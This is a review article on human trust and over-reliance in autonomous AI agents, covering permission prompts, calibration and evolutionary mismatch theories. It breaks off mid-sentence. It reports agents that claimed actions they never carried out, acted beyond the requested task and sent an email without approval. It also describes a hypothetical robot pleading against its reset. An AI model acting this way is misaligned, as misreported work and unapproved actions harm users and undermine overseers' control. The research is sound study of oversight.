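# How People Respond to Autonomous AI Agents, and Where Human Judgement Fits Them Badly

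## What an AI agent is and what it means to trust one

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending email, rather than only answering questions. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. Developers connect the model to tools such as a mail account, a web browser or a computer's command line. Companies began to market these systems in earnest at the end of 2024, and people now use them to write software, gather information and handle office work. Psychologists and computer scientists who study how people respond to agents draw on human factors engineering, whose researchers have spent decades observing pilots, ship crews and plant operators at work with automatic equipment. Much of that research concerns trust, particularly whether people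 depend on a machine when it deserves their trust.

Researchers have not settled on one definition of an agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an analysis by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines an agent as any AI system with tools that let it take actions. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues put more weight on planning and rank systems by how much the model controls. At the lowest level, the software only displays the model's text. Higher up, the model picks between prepared paths, then chooses which function to run and with what inputs, then decides what to do next and when to stop. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code. The word "agent" can therefore cover anything from a mail program that suggests a reply, near the bottom of the scale, to a system that works through a whole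 inbox, near the top. Mitchell and her colleagues conclude that risks to people grow as users cede control, though they argue this from published research and product descriptions and did not measure harm.

### One task from instruction to result

Suppose a user with 400 unread messages types, "Sort my inbox, answer the simple questions and tell me what needs my attention." The software passes this instruction to the model with a list of available tools, which might include opening, labelling, archiving, drafting and sending messages. The model produces a request to use one tool, for example to list the unread messages. The software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model produces its next request. This cycle repeats, perhaps several hundred times, until the model produces a closing report. The user never specified what counts as a simple question,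 whether old invoices may be archived, or whether "answer" means to draft or to send, so the model's output settles these matters along the way.

The user has several chances to intervene. Before the work starts, they can withhold a tool, so that the agent can label messages but not send any, and they can ask to see a plan. During the work, the agent may show a permission prompt, which asks the user to allow or refuse one action. The user can also watch what the agent does and interrupt it. Agents sometimes stop on their own. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the most common reason for stopping was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and 11% of stops were requests for approval or confirmation, as classified by Claude itself. Afterwards, the user can read the closing report, check the sent folder and restore what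 the agent archived, but any mistaken reply will already have reached its recipient.

Permission prompts demand the most from the user, since a long task can produce hundreds of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts and 61% of plans. In auto mode, an automatic classifier replaces most of the prompts. It checks each action, allows routine ones and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user. With auto mode, the user mostly stops judging single actions and has to decide whether to trust the agent and the classifier together.

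### Delegation, trust and reliance

A user who gives an agent the inbox is delegating, which means giving it the authority to carry out a task, including discretion over how to do it. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, regard this discretion as unavoidable because people give instructions in ordinary language and leave most of the steps open. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, hold that a delegator also transfers responsibility and accountability. With present agents, users transfer these only partly, since they still have to answer to whoever received the wrong reply.

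Some experiments use "delegation" more narrowly. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) distinguish delegation from consultation, in which a person asks for suggestions but makes the decision. In their experiment, though, participants delegated by accepting the system's answer to a single item. Someone who hands an inbox to an agent accepts hundreds of decisions in advance and will never see most of them, so findings about single-item delegation should be applied to this broader kind only with caution.

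Trust is a person's belief that a system will do what they need when they cannot fully check it. Reliance is what the person does with the system, such as accepting its output or letting it act, whatever they believe about it. This distinction comes largely from Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, which researchers still use as a starting point. Strictly, Lee and See describe trust as an attitude that rests on beliefs. The attitude shapes an intention, which becomes behaviour only as far as circumstances permit. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves.

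People can also rely on an agent without trusting it. A user with a deadline may doubt the agent but let it answer the mail anyway. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists influences on reliance besides trust, including saving time, reducing workload and exploring what a system can do. Researchers therefore need more than a trust questionnaire to learn what people do, and more than a log of approvals to learn what they believe.

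### Why a high approval rate proves little

Over-reliance means accepting a system's output or action when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Both depend on whether the output or action was right, which the user often doesn't know at the time. If an agent proposes 100 actions, of which 95 are right and 5 are wrong, and the user accepts 98, then the user has accepted at least 3 wrong actions.

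| | User accepts | User rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action is right | 94 | 1 (under-reliance) | 95 |
| Action is wrong | 4 (over-reliance) | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 98 | 2 | 100 |

This user has made the correct decision 95 times out of 100, the same number as a user who accepted everything without reading would have. The user caught one of the five errors but also refused one good action.

The approval rate alone could not have shown this. If an agent makes two errors in 100 actions, a user who approves 98 may have caught both. If it makes five, the same user must have missed at least three, because they refused only two actions. Even when the approval rate exactly matches the agent's reliability, with five errors and five refusals, the user may have refused five correct actions and approved every error.

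Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, make the same objection to studies that count agreement with an AI system as good reliance. If the system is accurate, people who simply comply with it will score well. Appropriate reliance requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Raees and Papangelis searched for experiments that measured this objectively and kept 22 of 729 results. Twenty of the 22 tested novices, so there is little evidence here on how experienced users behave.

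Calibration is how closely a person's trust in a system to do a task matches its reliability on that task. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds what the system can do, which can lead to misuse, and "distrust" for trust that falls short, which can lead to disuse. In some paper mills, for example, distrustful operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit.

Good calibration would not be enough to help the user in the table. Someone can correctly believe that the agent gets 95 actions in 100 right without knowing which five are wrong. Lee and See therefore add two properties, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability; with poor resolution, a user trusts a mediocre system and an excellent one about equally. Specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment. A user with specific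 trust might let the agent file newsletters unsupervised but personally read every reply it drafts to a lawyer. Biswas and colleagues note from earlier research that trust calibration often lags behind a system's true performance, which is a problem for anyone whose agent changes with each new model.

### Automation bias and automation complacency

Over-reliance is an outcome, and human factors researchers have concentrated on two possible causes. Automation bias is relying on a system's advice instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. For example, a user might delete a message because the agent labels it fraudulent, without looking at the sender's address. Automation complacency is monitoring a system less than its failure rate and the stakes require. A user who glances only once at the list of actions while an agent spends an hour on important correspondence may be complacent,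 even if the agent gives no advice.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the evidence on both problems, which researchers had usually treated separately, and proposed a single model based on attention to explain them. They found that complacency arises when a person is doing several things at once and manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. People who delegate to an agent are often in this position, since they hand over the inbox to do something else.

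A missed error does not by itself establish either cause. A user may examine a proposed action carefully but lack the knowledge to see what is wrong with it. Light monitoring is also not always complacent. Checking one newsletter in fifty may be sensible when the agent seldom misfiles one and the user can easily find it again.

### What trust in a machine rests on

Lee and See group the grounds for trusting automation under performance, process and purpose, a division that Lee had proposed with the psychologist Neville Moray in 1992. Performance is what the system achieves, including how reliable it has been. Process is how the system works, and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether it is being used as they intended. Trust based on only one of these grounds tends to be fragile. People reason from one ground to another. For example, a user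 who knows that a company designed a filter for newsletters will expect it to handle them well, even before seeing any results.

An AI agent weakens all of these grounds to some degree. A good record at filing is weak evidence of how the same agent will answer a complaint. The user mostly sees the agent's process through its own account, which may be false. Mittal and colleagues collected 6,623 reports of agent failures from Reddit, and in about 10% of them the agent had reported actions it never carried out. Purpose is even harder to use as a guide, because a general-purpose agent has no single job and takes its goal from each instruction.

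Lee and See add that in dealings between people, purpose corresponds to goodwill, the sense that the other party means well. Users who apply that idea to software may credit it with intentions based only on a polite tone. It is a separate question whether they do so because of evolutionary mismatch, in which a tendency that once served people well gives poor results in a new environment.

### From advice to action

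An adviser's mistake has no effect until somebody acts on it. If a system only recommends a reply, nothing is sent when the user does nothing. When an agent has permission to send the reply itself, a user who does nothing has in effect accepted it. Users can therefore over-rely on an agent without deciding to, simply because they are distracted or out of the room when it acts.

Actions also differ in whether they can be undone. Tomašev and colleagues contrast drafting an email with sending one, and flagging a database entry with deleting the database. They argue that irreversible actions call for stricter limits on an agent's authority. Such actions appear to be rare, as Claude classified only 0.8% of actions as irreversible in Anthropic's analysis of agents built by its customers. But nearly half of the actions came from software engineering, where an agent may make dozens of small edits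 for every step with lasting effect. The low share is therefore weak reassurance, since an agent can take many harmless actions and still send one disastrous message.

Older automation also acted, but within a fixed set of functions. Mittal and colleagues point out that agents interpret loosely worded requests across an open range of tasks, so a user cannot list in advance everything that might need forbidding. The Reddit reports fell into 23 kinds of failure. Work outside the requested task made up 7.5% of the reports, and consequential action without asking made up another 4.2%. These are shares of what people chose to complain about and do not show how often agents fail. When the researchers put the 23 kinds to 73 experienced users, the kinds that users rated as most severe were also those they considered hardest to notice. The ratings reflect users' opinions, not a test of whether they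 could detect the failures.

When an agent has an open range of actions, its user has to judge whether it was entitled to act as well as whether it acted correctly. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) asked 20 computer science students to complete five tasks with OpenClaw, an agent that can run commands, edit files and send messages. After each task, the students rated from 1 to 5 how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting. The average was 4.65 for drafting and sending an email to a professor, but 2.40 for checking which version of an assignment to submit, although the researchers had rated that task's stakes highest. In the assignment task, the agent gave an answer that students could verify before acting on it.

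All 20 students objected that the agent sent the email without a confirmation step, though most found its content adequate or good. The researchers call this delegation regret, meaning that the user accepts the quality of the work but regrets that the agent did it without approval. The sample is small, and the email task also received the lowest ratings for success, so doubts about quality may explain part of the accompanying drop in trust. Still, whether the work is good is a separate question from whether the agent should have acted without approval, and a table with rows only for right and wrong actions has no row for a good email that should have waited. The wording of an instruction does not always settle whether the agent should wait. One student had told the agent to send the message once it was written, and still thought it should have stopped for a person to review it first.

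## Evolved tendencies that may shape how people respond to agents

A user who takes an agent's polite tone as a sign of goodwill is applying a rule that works fairly well with people. Evolutionary psychologists, who explain habits of mind by the problems human ancestors faced, suspect that natural selection produced many such rules and that some of them fail with machines, which would be a case of evolutionary mismatch. In *The evolutionary mismatch hypothesis*, Li, Van Vugt and Colarelli (2018) set out the principles of mismatch for psychologists, who had been using the idea unsystematically.

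### Mismatch as a claim in steps

Li and colleagues describe a psychological adaptation as a mechanism that takes in a cue, applies a decision rule and produces a thought, feeling or action. A claim of mismatch then has four steps:

1. In the environment where people evolved, a cue usually went with something that mattered for survival or reproduction.
2. Natural selection favoured people who responded to the cue in a certain way.
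3. The environment changed faster than the tendency could, and the cue now occurs without the thing it used to predict.
4. People respond to the cue as before, and the response serves them badly.

Their main example is sweet food. Sweetness once led people to fruit, yams and honey, so "eat the sweetest thing" was a good rule. *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition* describes it as a rule to eat food at once if it tastes sweet. The same rule now leads people to sweets and fizzy drinks, which they prefer to fruit. Li and colleagues call this a hijacked mismatch, because a new stimulus outcompetes the one the mechanism evolved to handle. A mismatch can also arise when a cue goes missing or a response loses its old benefit. For example, people still favour tall, strong leaders, although running an office requires neither height nor strength.

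Anxiety is unpleasant but may come from a mechanism that is working properly, so a bad outcome alone does not show a mismatch. Li and colleagues therefore ask anyone who proposes a mismatch to name the mechanism's function, its decision rule, and the inputs and outputs it evolved to handle, and then to show that the inputs or the consequences have changed. They do not require proof of harm, but anyone who uses the theory to explain mistakes with AI agents does need it, because the mistakes are what they are trying to explain.

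*Applying an evolutionary mismatch framework to understand disease susceptibility* (Lea, Clark and colleagues, 2023) sets a stricter test for mismatch in medicine. The condition must be more common or severe in the new environment, a specific environmental difference must account for it, and a bodily mechanism must connect the two. Heart disease meets much of this standard. People who live by hunting, herding or small-scale farming have very little of it, and they get five to ten times as much daily physical activity as adults in industrial societies. Even in medicine, Lea and colleagues find only a handful of clear genetic cases. One involves variants of the gene *APOL1* that protect against a parasite common in Africa but raise the risk of kidney disease among African Americans.

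The case that the theory applies to AI is much less complete. In *Artificial Intelligence, Fundamental Motives, and Evolutionary Mismatch*, Lim, Yong and Tan (2025) apply it by reviewing studies that other researchers did for other purposes. They recommend comparing societies that have adopted AI to different degrees, but this remains a proposal.

### Why false alarms can be worth their cost

Part of the argument about AI rests on error management theory, which concerns decisions under uncertainty when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. Suppose someone hears a rustle in the grass and must decide whether to act as if an agent, such as a lion or an enemy, made it. Let *p* be the probability that an agent did. Let C_false be the loss from acting as if there is an agent when there is none, and C_miss the loss from ignoring the noise when there is one. Correct decisions are assumed to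 involve no loss.

Treating the noise as an agent then costs (1 − *p*) × C_false on average, and ignoring it costs *p* × C_miss. The cautious choice is cheaper when

(1 − *p*) × C_false < *p* × C_miss,

which rearranges to

*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If a false alarm and a miss are equally harmful, a person does best to react to a noise when there is more than a 50% chance that an agent made it. If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, that threshold drops to 1%.

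Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, reaches the same figure slightly differently. In his example, running away uses 100 calories and prevents the loss of 10,000 in a lion attack, so running is worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion is above 100/10,000, or 1%. Nesse counts the 100 calories used in running even when the lion is real, so failing to run from a real lion loses only 9,900 more than running would. The formula above therefore gives 100/(100 + 9,900), which is also 1%. Nesse adds that 99% of responses will be false alarms. Strictly, this is true only of responses to noises exactly at the threshold, because clearer signs of a lion would less often be false alarms.

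The rule concerns what to do, and a person can follow it without any mistaken belief. Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020) illustrate this in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs* with a bet that pays 10,000 dollars with a probability of 1% and otherwise loses one dollar. A person can be right to take the bet while knowing they will probably lose the dollar. Similarly, a person may run from a rustle while correctly believing that it was almost certainly the wind. Jumpy behaviour is therefore weak evidence that evolution has given people distorted beliefs about the world.

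Selection can also sharpen perception rather than only make people jumpy. In the mathematical model of *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition*, the best degree of bias depends on the difference in harm between the two errors, while the best investment in telling the cases apart depends on their combined harm. When both errors are very harmful, selection should produce sharper perception with little bias in either direction.

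### Agency detection

Agency detection is the tendency to perceive a being with intentions behind an event or pattern. Scholars of religion proposed that humans have an oversensitive mechanism for this, and used it to explain belief in unseen gods and spirits. *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs* (Reinecke, Ting and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to chatbots. For our ancestors, the cue might have been a rustle, a movement that seemed to have a goal, or a reply that fit what someone had just said. A chatbot produces fitting replies with no living creature behind them.

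Studies of infants suggest that conversation could be a cue. In an experiment that Reinecke and colleagues describe, babies of 12 to 13 months watched an adult talk to a box covered in brown fur, which "answered" in varying beeps. When the box turned, the babies followed its "gaze" as they would a person's, which they do not do with lifeless objects. Across several such studies, infants relied more on conversation than on whether a thing looked like an animal or moved by itself. The response appears early in life, but one-year-olds have already been talked to for a year, so we cannot tell from these experiments whether the tendency is inborn or quickly learned.

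Expectation also has a strong effect. Reinecke and colleagues describe a virtual-reality experiment by Andersen and others in which people walked through a forest looking for other beings, though it contained none. The experimenters told participants that the chance of meeting one was either 5% or 95%, and made the forest either clear or misty. People reported more beings in the mist, but their expectations had the largest effect. Reinecke and colleagues suggest that something similar happened to Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. In his published interview with the model, he assumed from the start that it was sentient and asked whether it wanted more people to know.

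There is little experimental support for a special agency detector that danger switches on. Maij, van Schie and van Elk (2019), in *The boundary conditions of the hypersensitive agency detection device*, tested whether threat makes people more likely to perceive agents, as the lion story implies, and found little evidence for it. Efferson and colleagues looked for an effect on choices. In their laboratory, 670 people guessed whether a hidden state was red or blue. The probability of red was one third, and each person saw a private signal that was right 60% of the time. For some groups, the experimenters doubled the cost of a wrong guess when the state was red. For others, they tried to suggest an unseen agent by changing the wording of the red-state payoffs from "Your income rises" to "We will reward you", and by describing a fall in income as a punishment.

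The costs had a large effect on guesses, while the wording had no detectable effect. The formula above shows how costs alone can change which guess is better. After a red signal, the probability of red is 3/7 (about 43%). With equal costs the threshold is 50%, so the better guess is blue. With doubled costs the threshold falls to 33%, so the better guess is red, even though the guesser's belief hasn't changed.

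Defenders of agency detection can reply that changing the wording on a screen is a weak substitute for a noise in the dark. Efferson and colleagues conclude from their model that a biased belief may be hard to detect in behaviour unless the bias is strong. Another reply abandons only the idea of a special detector. On this view, people perceive agents through the same general process of prediction that they use for everything else, which would fit the forest experiment. The objection therefore weakens one account of the mechanism, but not the observation that people readily perceive agents where there are none.

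An AI agent that sorts an inbox over several hundred steps, however, is pursuing a goal, so a user who perceives goal-directed behaviour in it is not raising a false alarm. The mistake is to infer that the agent also has something to lose, as people who pursue goals do. A human assistant who sends the wrong reply may feel embarrassed, and may lose the job if it happens again, but the user is wrong to expect an agent to take care for reasons like these.

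If agency detection works as the theory describes, it should first make people cautious, as when someone hears a rustle, assumes it is a lion and runs away. Some other tendency must then explain why people would trust an AI agent with their email.

### Anthropomorphism and social responses to machines

Anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits, feelings or intentions to something that is not human, might fill that gap. In an influential account by the psychologist Nicholas Epley and his colleagues, people do this more when knowledge about humans comes readily to mind, when they want to explain and predict what a thing will do, and when they want company. According to *The Interpersonal ELIZA Effect* (Riehm, 2026), the desire for company has the narrowest experimental support of the three, and a later replication found a weaker effect.

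The best-known case is ELIZA, a program that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966. It imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' sentences into questions. Weizenbaum reported that users, including his secretary, confided in it as though it understood them. Riehm points out that the source is Weizenbaum's recollection ten years later, with no record made at the time. He regards the episode as the origin of a question and "no evidence for an answer".

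Experimental evidence began to accumulate in the 1990s, when the communication researchers Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves and their colleagues developed the view that computers are social actors, meaning that people apply social rules to them without thinking. In one experiment, people worked with a computer and then rated its performance. They gave kinder ratings when that computer asked for the ratings than when a different computer did, as if to spare its feelings, even though they knew that computers have no feelings.

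*The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) repeated an original experiment from this research and found that people no longer treated a desktop computer as if it were human. Heyselaar suggests that the theory may hold only for emerging technology. That would explain why the older findings differ from hers, but it would also weaken the evolutionary account. If social responses fade as a machine becomes familiar, people can unlearn them, and the same might happen with agents.

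Macrine (2026), in *The Embodied Hijack*, takes the opposite position, arguing that throughout human evolution, fluent and responsive conversation came only from living bodies that could be hungry, hurt or killed. Masks and puppets separate some signs of a person from the person, but somebody still wears the mask or works the puppet. In her view, conversational language models are the first things to produce all these signs without such a body, and the brain's expectation of a living speaker is so old and strong that being told otherwise does not remove it. In terms of mismatch theory, conversation is a cue that used to predict a vulnerable living being.

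Macrine makes three testable predictions. Social responses to fluent systems should persist when people are told that the system has no mind, grow stronger as systems become more fluent and responsive, and vary separately from what people say they believe. She proposes an experiment in which all participants are given the same explanation that a model has no inner life, but half use it through text and half through a synthetic voice that speaks in the first person. If she is right, both groups will give similar answers about whether the system has a mind, but the voice group will disclose more to it and follow more of its advice. An experiment by Cohn and others with 2,165 participants offers partial support, since adding a synthetic voice raised both anthropomorphism scores and the perceived accuracy of the information. First-person pronouns had mixed effects on trust.

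The fading response to desktop computers doesn't contradict this account, because desktop computers never produced sustained conversation. But for the same reason, the account doesn't explain why people were polite to those computers in the 1990s. Macrine also limits her argument to conversational systems and excludes models with tools, lasting memory or the software that lets them act. Those features make a system an agent, so her hypothesis covers an agent's conversation with its user but doesn't address the work delegated to it.

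Hromatko, Tonković and colleagues (2026) tested responses to robots directly in *When a feature becomes a bug*. They asked 519 people to imagine owning a home robot with a manufacturing defect that might endanger the household. The maker wanted them to reset the robot, which would erase its memories, but the robot pleaded with them not to and appealed to their shared past. Each participant saw one of six pictures of the robot, with a male or female face that looked fully human, ambiguous or plainly robotic. Participants then rated from 0 to 10 how sure they were that they would deactivate it and how much discomfort this would cause them.

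People who were generally more inclined to attribute minds to things such as oceans, animals and computers were less willing to deactivate the robot. Those who scored three points higher on the ten-point measure of this tendency scored about one point lower on willingness. People who like to analyse how systems work were more willing. Empathy predicted discomfort but not the decision. The robot's appearance had no detectable effect on the decision, although the researchers had expected one.

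Hromatko and colleagues regard their results as consistent with mismatch, but the result for appearance is evidence against it. If a human face sets off an evolved social reaction, a fully human face should have protected the robot better than one with metal parts and lights, and it did not. The researchers suggest that still pictures may be too weak a stimulus. Participants may also have been responding to language rather than faces, and all six robots pleaded fluently, so every participant received that cue. A comparison with a robot that displayed only an error message would help to settle this. The experiment shows that people differ in how far they extend social consideration to a machine, but it does not show where the tendency came from.

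Such responses may also lead to over-reliance. Reinecke and colleagues cite studies showing that people who described the voice assistant Alexa in human terms also trusted it more, and that giving a self-driving car a name, a gender and a voice increased trust in it. They expect people who see a chatbot as human-like to accept more of both its accurate and its inaccurate statements. That would increase reliance overall without helping a user find the five wrong actions in a hundred.

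### Deference, and what confident language used to cost

Lim and colleagues describe prestige as status that others grant freely to someone who seems competent or senior. Staying close to such people and copying them would have let people acquire skills with less effort. The cues to prestige are skill, assurance and the respect of others, which predicted useful knowledge. When Lim and colleagues apply status to AI, however, they write about people's fear of losing jobs and standing to it. The idea that users defer to a confident agent as they would to a respected elder extends their theory, and they do not test it.

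Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that people have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation because communication could not last without them. If listeners believed every confident speaker, speakers would gain by deceiving them, and listeners who were deceived too often would do better to stop listening. Listeners therefore filter what they hear, partly by judging whether the source is competent and means well, and partly by comparing the content with what they already know.

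Judging a claim by its source works because the signs of a good source are hard to fake for long. People usually have to learn some tax law to sound like a tax lawyer. Those who speak confidently and turn out to be wrong lose standing with people they will meet again. Friendliness takes time and attention, which people tend to keep for those they care about or need. Swindlers sometimes fake these signs successfully, but each is harder to keep up for someone who is ignorant or ill-disposed.

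A language model produces a confident wrong sentence by the same process, and with about the same amount of computing, as a confident right one. A warm tone takes no more computing than a cold one, and unlike a person in a small community, the model has no reputation to protect. Its developer can lose customers over bad answers, but this happens later and seldom because of a single sentence. Invented references are one example. In tests that Reinecke and colleagues cite, between 11% and 43% of the references in lists produced by GPT-4, a model from 2023, did not exist. An invented reference has an author, a title and a date, like a real one, and these details once indicated that somebody had looked up the source.

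This fits the four steps better than any case so far, but fluency is still partly a sign of knowledge. Capable models are both fluent and often right, so a user who defers to one may be making a sensible choice. But a model's fluency is a weaker guide to whether a particular sentence is right than a human expert's, because experts often hesitate audibly when they stray outside their field. If developers trained a model to express doubt exactly when it was likely to be wrong, its confidence would become informative again.

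People also remain vigilant about the content of what an agent writes. A user will notice if a well-written draft gives the wrong date for a meeting they attended, but may have no way to notice a mistake about contract law. If people are vigilant in this way, rather than generally gullible, polished language should do the most damage where users cannot check the content or do not read it. People often delegate in these circumstances. Confirming this expectation would not by itself support the evolutionary explanation, because users who don't know contract law would have trouble catching legal mistakes whether or not their vigilance evolved.

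### Alarm at what people can see

Certain cues also trigger fear. Lim and colleagues gather studies in which snakes, spiders, angry faces, unfamiliar men and dark alleys put people on their guard. In one, people who already felt threatened saw anger in neutral faces. Such cues are visible and close, and for most of human history they were a fair guide to what could kill someone within minutes.

A harmful action by an agent usually comes with none of the signals that used to accompany danger. If an agent forwards a confidential file to the wrong address, the user sees a line of text that looks like the hundred lines before it. Slow harms raise a similar difficulty. Li and colleagues argue that people use natural resources carelessly because small groups of ancestors could pollute a place lightly and move on, so they had little need for alarm at damage that builds up over years. An agent that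 mislabels a few invoices each week does this kind of gradual damage.

The error-management rule does not protect the user here. Suppose that refusing a harmless action wastes one minute and approving a harmful one leads to 99 minutes of repairs. The user should then refuse any action with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. A person who hears a rustle in the grass may apply the rule automatically, out of fear, but a user has to deliberately estimate the probability of harm and the time each mistake would waste for each permission prompt.

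The opposite failure, alarm without danger, is easier to cause. Lim and colleagues reproduce a fraudulent email that invokes the recipient's employer and hints at bad consequences to rush the recipient into handing over confidential information. Anyone can write a message that sounds urgent, and AI makes it easy to tailor the message to its target.

Of the four tendencies, this one has the least evidence that bears on AI agents. The studies of snakes and angry faces show that some cues attract attention, but they do not show that people overlook a forwarded file because it came without such a cue. People may overlook it because they have seen a hundred harmless lines and expect another. People can also worry about dangers that are neither immediate nor visible. Thousands, for example, have signed statements about the risk that AI will cause human extinction.

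### The argument turned on AI ethicists

In *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip*, the philosopher Bracanović (2026) thinks that some of this worry is itself a product of mismatch. He argues that scholars of AI ethics treat too many developments as pressing moral problems because of three evolved tendencies: to perceive agents too readily, to turn situations that merely arouse emotion into moral issues, and to pass on morally charged information faster than other kinds. Professional training may not protect them. In experiments by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and a colleague, professional philosophers, including some with doctorates in ethics, judged moral dilemmas differently depending on the order in which they read them, as other people did.

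Bracanović acknowledges that nobody has studied whether AI ethicists over-detect agency, and calls his evidence circumstantial. Much of it consists of counts of search results and publications. In March 2026, a Google search for "AI apocalypse" returned about 595,000 results, against 384,000 for "nuclear apocalypse", and an academic database held 3,268 publications on AI ethics, more than twice as many as on civil disobedience. These figures measure how much people write about a subject, and judging whether that is too much requires a separate estimate of how much concern the subject deserves. Bracanović says he does not aim to decide which concerns are overrated.

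He also offers a non-evolutionary explanation: ethicists win funding and publish papers by finding problems, and one who concludes that a technology is harmless has little left to write about. If career incentives alone can produce the excess worry, the evolutionary explanation adds little. Someone who thinks ethicists worry too little could also make an equally good evolutionary argument, that natural selection left them insensitive to slow and invisible threats.

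### A theory that fits both trust and aversion

The most serious objection to evolutionary explanations of how people respond to AI is that they can account for both aversion and over-trust, so neither response is strong evidence for them. Lim and colleagues predict that people will distrust human-like AI because its novelty marks it as a member of an out-group. They cite experiments in which people gave less money to machines than to humans, and blasted robots from a rival team with more noise than they did human rivals. They also predict that people will be too credulous about what AI produces, because the mind did not evolve to process such material, and cite experiments in which readers found AI-written news as credible as the work of real news organisations.

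Error management theory does not remove the difficulty. As Riehm observes, it "fixes no direction on its own" and predicts too much or too little of a response depending on which error is more harmful. That is easy to guess for lions but not for believing a fluent stranger, since too much trust could lose an ancestor their food and too little could lose them an ally. The problem is also older than AI. Li and colleagues report that some researchers explain depression after childbirth as a mismatch with modern conditions, while others explain it as an adaptation that reduces a mother's investment when conditions for raising a child are poor. Correlational data have supported both explanations. Cofnas (2016), in *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch*, complained that scientists had generally worked without a clear definition of mismatch.

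Lim and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that people react to the same information differently depending on which motive is active, and that the out-group reaction should weaken when a machine joins their own side. In some studies, consistent with this, people show more empathy towards robots on their own team and compete less with them than with humans on the other team. The two predictions also apply to different situations, since people tend to rate content lower when they know AI made it and find it credible when they don't know.

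Users of an AI agent, however, know that it is an AI. The out-group argument therefore implies that they should be suspicious of it, which fits poorly with handing over an inbox. Macrine instead hypothesizes that the response to a system's conversation persists even when users know what the system is. Both arguments start from people's readiness to perceive agents, but they differ on how this knowledge affects that readiness.

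Reinecke and colleagues propose to teach students how language models work, warn them about anthropomorphism, and show them a plausible error in an AI-written essay. Macrine expects such teaching to have limited and short-lived effects, and would instead remove the cues that encourage anthropomorphism, such as the synthetic voice, the first-person phrasing and the claims to understand. An experiment could test this disagreement by giving some users of an agent the lesson and others an interface without those cues, then counting how many wrong actions each group approved.

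## Explanations from attention, learning and incentives

Teaching people how language models work and removing an agent's synthetic voice are both meant to reduce people's social response to the agent. On a rival account, most over-reliance involves no such response, and users approve wrong actions because checking takes time, attention fades, earlier approvals turned out well and employers reward speed. If so, people would make much the same mistakes with a machine that didn't use language. Attention and learning also evolved, so the two accounts disagree about whether over-reliance comes mainly from tendencies to respond to apparent minds or from general tendencies that affect any repetitive task.

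### When checking an action pays

Suppose an agent asks permission for one action. Let *p* be the chance that the action is harmful, *L* the loss if it goes ahead, *d* the chance that a check catches the harm, and *c* the cost of checking. A user who approves without looking loses *p* × *L* on average. A user who checks pays *c* every time, and still loses *L* when the action is harmful and the check misses it. Checking is therefore cheaper when

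*c* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L* < *p* × *L*,

which rearranges to

*p* × *L* × *d* > *c*.

Approving a prompt without reading it can be sensible or wasteful, depending on *d*, the chance that a worker who reads the prompt stops a harmful action. Suppose an action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $500 loss, and a worker who costs $60 an hour needs ten seconds to read the prompt. Reading it costs about $0.17, which is worthwhile only if *d* is above one third. In an Anthropic test that Simon Willison reported, 13.6% of paid testers refused a planted dangerous command. If *d* is 0.136, reading the prompt prevents an average of $0.07 in losses. If *d* is 0.9, it prevents $0.45. Over 300 such prompts, the worker spends 50 minutes, or $50, on reading and prevents an average of about $20 in losses in the first case and $135 in the second.

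People do seem to respond to how much effort checking takes and what they gain from it. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) had people solve mazes with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Among 114 participants, raising the bonus for each correct maze from $0.01 to $0.50 reduced over-reliance. When the display highlighted in blue the places where the AI's route crossed a wall, which made checking easier and more likely to succeed, over-reliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw that version. The researchers conclude that over-reliance is a strategic choice. However, a route through a wall is easier to recognise than a harmful computer command.

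### What the formula leaves out

The most serious omission is losses that fall on other people. Suppose a customer bears most of the $500 loss and the worker bears only $50. Even if *d* is 0.9, the check is worth less than $0.05 to the worker, so the worker will skip it, even though it would save the two of them together $0.45 on average.

Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, used similar reasoning to defend computer users who ignore security advice. Banks reimburse most victims of online fraud, so the effort customers spend following the advice mainly protects the banks. Even when victims bear the whole loss, following the advice can take more time than it saves. If an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim loses ten hours, advice that takes every user more than 0.98 seconds a day wastes more time than the attack does. This calculation counts only the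 users' own time, but an agent's mistakes can also harm people who never had the chance to refuse an action.

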